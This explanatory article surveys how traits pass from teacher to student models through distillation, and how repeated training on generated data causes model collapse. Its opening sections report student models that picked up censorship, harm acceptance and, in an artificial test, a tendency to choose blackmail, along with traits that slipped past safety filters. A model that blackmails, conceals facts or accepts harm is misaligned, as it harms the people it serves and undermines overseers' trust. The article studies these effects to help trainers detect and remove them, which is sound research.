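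The two tests differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. CTGT's student was a large model that had already learned how to answer political questions, and its training data were almost all about finance. Conmy's student had no such training and had to learn how to answer everything from Qwen. Conmy mentions follow-up work that points to more general political content as a possible cause, and a financial dataset would contain little of that. So CTGT's finding is reassuring about narrow training of an established model, but it doesn't show that a base model would avoid picking up censorship from a teacher that trains it to answer questions in general.

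### What filtering can and can't do

It is worth filtering out answers that openly express a trait, but filtering works much less well when the trait is spread thinly over many examples, because the filter judges each example separately while the student learns from all of them together. Conmy trained a Qwen base model on answers from a Gemma model that often expresses distress when told it is wrong. When a filter removed 1,011 of 20,000 answers for any sign of negative emotion, the student's average distress score was 0.68 out of 10. A stricter filter removed 1,988 answers, and the score was 0.63. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a student misaligned.

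Replacing a teacher's answers can remove unwanted behavior that persists when the answers are simply deleted. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 10,000 prompts. The student learned to doubt that the year was 2026, and it often chose blackmail in an artificial test. Deleting the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned dates barely changed the doubts, and deleting the 540 that involved role-play barely changed the blackmail. Both problems went away when the researchers kept those prompts but replaced the answers with ones from other models that lacked the habits.

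The likely reason is that deleting prompts leaves the student with no instruction for those situations, so it extends what it learned from the rest of the teacher's answers. A replacement answer shows it what to do. Conmy found the same with censorship. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from a Gemma model lowered the rate at which the student denied facts from over 30% to about 5%, while adding the same prompts with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%.

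Replacement requires a second teacher without the trait and a trainer who knows which prompts matter. The link between role-play and blackmail was not obvious beforehand, and Google DeepMind found it by trying several guesses. Trainers cannot make such guesses about a trait that nobody has thought to look for.

On-policy distillation leaves even less to filter, because the trait comes through the teacher's scores instead of its text. Tang and colleagues removed every mention of the favourite animal from the students' text, but the preference still passed between most pairs of different models. Much of the preference came through the small probabilities the teacher gave to animal names that never appeared in the text. In *Imprinting*, a teacher's scores alone made Qwen and Granite students more willing to accept harm.

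Correcting the student afterwards helps only partly. *Imprinting* trained the students of the harm-accepting teacher to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. The Qwen student then chose the safer action 39.3% of the time, up from 31.0%, but a student of the original teacher reached 52.1% after the same training.

Another approach is to examine the trained student instead of the data. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained models that handle both text and images on number lists from a teacher with a favourite animal. When they used a student to interpret the prompts for an image generator, the generator drew that animal more often. They also developed a method that identified the trait from the weights of nearly every student they tested, including traits that never appeared in the pictures. These were simple preferences, and a tendency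 such as accepting harm for a practical goal may be much harder to recognise this way.

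## Models trained on earlier models for many generations

If developers train a second model on a first model's outputs, a third on the second's and so on, losses too small to matter in one round can add up. The resulting loss of variety and accuracy is called model collapse. The concern is mostly about training text collected from the web, because earlier models now write a growing share of it.

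### Fitting the same curve a hundred times

The simplest case uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose only two parameters are the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose we draw 100 samples from a curve with variance 1 and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. We then draw 100 new samples from the fitted curve, fit again, and repeat.

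The best-fitting mean is the samples' own average. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance comes out too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/100. After k generations the expected variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^k\sigma_0^2 .$$

That gives 0.99 after one generation, 0.90 after ten and 0.37 after 100.

Rare values disappear first. In the original curve, about one value in 370 lies more than three units from the mean. With a variance of 0.37 and the same mean, fewer than one in a million do. The mean also drifts, because each fit adds sampling error and no later generation is fitted to the original data. After 100 generations, the drift has a standard deviation of about 0.8.

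Statisticians usually correct for the shrinkage by dividing by 99 instead of 100. This keeps the expected variance at 1, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance in each run still goes to zero. The average stays at 1 because a few runs have very large variances. In a typical run, the variance after 100 generations is about 0.36 with the correction and 0.13 without it.

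The same happens to words. Suppose each model only learns how often every word occurs, then writes a text as long as the one it learned from. For a word that occurs λ times in a long original text, the formula in Suresh and colleagues gives the chance that it still occurs after k rounds as roughly

$$1-e^{-\lambda g_k},\qquad g_1=1,\quad g_{k+1}=1-e^{-g_k}.$$

A word that disappears in one generation cannot return in a later one. A word that occurs once has a 63% chance of surviving one generation and a 16% chance of surviving ten. A word that occurs ten times has an 82% chance of surviving ten generations.

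All of this slows down in proportion to the number of samples. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance takes about a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value. Chance alone would therefore take a very long time to ruin a model trained on a large body of text, so any faster decline must have another cause.

### The Wikipedia experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published the first prominent demonstration with a language model, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, in *Nature* in July 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens from the articles and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued this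 way to generation 9, running the whole experiment five times.

Perplexity on real Wikipedia text was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. Training on generated text instead made it 20 to 28 points worse, which is a large loss. But a perplexity of around 60 is still far better than 115, so the later models had learned part of the task. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

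The writing deteriorated more obviously. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation 0 model continued with church architecture, while the generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Over the generations, the models wrote more text that the first model rated as highly probable, but also some that it would almost never have produced. The bell curve example explains the first change. The second comes from new mistakes accumulating, which Shumailov and colleagues attribute to finite samples and to the limits of the models and the training procedure.

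The experiment's use of beam search to generate text probably sped up the decline. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling one, so it removes variety however large the dataset is. The bell curve example shows how discarding unlikely outputs can greatly reduce variety. If each generation discards the samples more than two standard deviations from the mean (fewer than 5% of them), the variance falls by about 23% per generation instead of 1%. After ten generations, less than 8% of it is left.

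### Replacing data and accumulating it

In that experiment, each generation's text replaced the text before it, apart from the 10% of real data kept in one version. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that the web doesn't work this way, since old text stays online when new text appears. They compared replacement with accumulation, in which each model trains on the original data plus everything earlier models generated.

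Linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs, helps explain why the two differ. The original dataset has T examples, and the numbers to be predicted contain random noise with variance σ². Each fitted model then produces T new examples, with fresh noise, for the next. The expected error of the nth model is

$$\text{replace: }\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n,\qquad \text{accumulate: }\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

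Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved the first formula, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended the argument to accumulation. When new data replaces the old, each generation adds the same amount of new error to what it inherits. When data accumulates, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so it shifts the fit 1/i as much as it would under replacement and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total added error therefore stays below a fixed limit, however many generations are trained.

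Accumulated datasets are also larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third case, in which the newest model's outputs replace all the data but match the accumulated dataset in size. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

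A growing dataset slows the decline, but the decline has a limit only if the old data is kept. Even then, the error ends up as much as 64% higher than if training had stopped with the real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also criticizes this practice, known as accumulation, because it can avoid collapse and still leave a worse model than real data alone.

For the language test, they pretrained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. The table shows the cross-entropy loss on held-out stories.

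| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace | Generation 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, writing at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2 design, 125 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | |

A rise in loss from 1.82 to 2.91 raises perplexity from about 6 to 18. The low temperature, which favours probable words much as beam search does, made replacing the old stories far more damaging but did almost no harm when they stayed in the data.

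The small improvement of 0.08 with accumulation could easily be due to longer training, so it doesn't show that the generated stories taught the models anything. Later models trained for longer because they made one pass through a bigger dataset. In a separate test on a fifth of the stories, making three passes instead of one lowered the first model's loss from 2.56 to 1.99.

Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates faces. Its error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and its pictures lost details such as glasses. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and *Position* (2025) found eight in the literature, some of which conflict. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes several of them, including error that grows without limit, which accumulation prevents in the regression case, and the disappearance of some part of the real data, which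 would cover the missing glasses. *Position* argues that people have turned a complicated set of findings into an oversimplified threat.

### How much real data is needed

There is no agreed percentage of real data needed to prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that when data accumulates, collapse can be avoided even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. The proof requires standard statistical assumptions and a dataset size that grows slowly with the number of generations. The paper also constructs artificial cases in which the assumptions fail and collapse comes arbitrarily fast. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) points to evidence that adding a small, fixed proportion of real data does not prevent collapse, but adding enough does.

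In the bell-curve example, a small share of real data keeps the variance from falling towards zero. If each generation is fitted to 90 samples from the previous curve and 10 fresh ones from the original, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its original value. With one fresh sample in every 100, it settles at about 66%. The fresh samples also keep correcting the mean as it drifts. But this is an easy case, because a bell curve can describe the original data exactly. A language model also makes errors that come from its design and training, and correcting those may take much more real text.

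### Checking the outputs

Developers usually discard the worst of a model's outputs before training on the rest. This filtering can make successive models improve instead of decline if it brings in information that the model lacks.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures. Each time, a second network kept the most realistic 10% of the pictures of each digit. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the generator reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for one trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without this filtering, the pictures degraded badly.

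The checking network had trained on 60,000 real digits, so real data still reached the generator indirectly, through the checker. Checkers trained on fewer digits brought smaller gains, and sometimes the generator got worse. Yi and colleagues prove for linear regression that the model moves towards whatever the checker treats as correct. If the checker is slightly wrong, the model improves for a while, then levels off or gets worse again. The model picks up the checker's errors much as a student model copies its teacher's, but more slowly.

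They also retrained a 135-million-parameter language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, keeping only the one-eighth of them that best matched human-written summaries. The model's scores rose and then levelled off. Without this selection, the scores fluctuated around their starting point and showed no clear collapse over the 15 rounds.

A model can sometimes check its own outputs. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Llama 2 improved after training on a selection it had made from its own outputs, but a mathematics model that used beam search did not. Checking also reduces variety. A checker that selects typical outputs discards rare ones, which has the same effect as cutting off the ends of the bell curve.

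### Synthetic text in pretraining

Several groups have measured what happens when a large share of a new model's pretraining text comes from another model. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic part of the training text by rephrasing web pages and writing textbook chapters from scratch.

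With large datasets, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary ones. Training on generated textbooks alone was clearly worse, which Kang and colleagues consider consistent with the predictions of collapse research. A rephrased page keeps the content a person wrote, while a textbook generated from scratch contains only what the model supplies. However, the web pages were unfiltered, so some of the benefit of rephrasing may have come from cleaning up bad text.

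In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) started from pages already selected for educational quality and had models rewrite them as mathematics problems, lists of questions and answers, tables or tutorials. For all four formats, training on an even mixture of rewrites and original pages gave higher average benchmark scores than training on rewrites alone. The scores were around 14, and the gap ranged from 0.1 points for mathematics problems to 2.0 for tutorials. The original pages mostly helped with everyday common sense.

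Variety in the generated text mattered more than how closely it followed instructions. One Qwen model followed the instructions for writing mathematics problems perfectly, but 115 of its 1,000 outputs began with the same words. A SmolLM2 model of the same size gave complete solutions only 68% of the time, but its most common opening appeared just three times. Student models learned more from SmolLM2's text, though part of its advantage may come from its earlier training on rewriting tasks.

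Kang and colleagues found that the best share of synthetic text was about 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues found 60% to 80%. Much of this disagreement probably comes from their tests, because Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted human text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark questions, which resemble some of the formats used for the rewritten text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues found a similar split within a single study, *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026). As computing power increased, the best share levelled off at 32% for predicting general text and 77% for answering questions. It reached 100% for mathematics and code, probably because the rewriting model had seen much better examples of both than the web pages contained.

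### One round and many

These pretraining studies all cover a single round, which need not cause collapse. In the bell-curve example, one round removes 1% of the variance, a loss that the benefit of a better teacher can easily outweigh. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's outputs. A model in such a network collapses only if its data trace back to a model cut off from any stable source. Even a model trained entirely on another model's outputs does not collapse if that other model is stable.

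The teacher doesn't have to be better than the student. Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture in which 32% of the text had been rewritten by another model, using about a tenth of the computing power used to train the rewriting model. The new model predicted text better than the rewriting model on 10 of 16 sources, and on average it clearly beat a model trained on natural text alone.

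They then set up an experiment much closer to the conditions for collapse. They had only 5 billion tokens of web text, and the rewriting model was the same size as the student and had trained on the same text. The only outside help was 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, which taught the rewriting model to follow the instructions. Students trained on web text plus rewrites still beat the best students trained on the web text alone, at every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. Students overfit after about three passes over the same pages, and rewrites gave them the same content in new words. Every rewrite also started from a page in the original collection, so mistakes could build up over only one generation. They did not use the improved students to rewrite the pages for the next generation.
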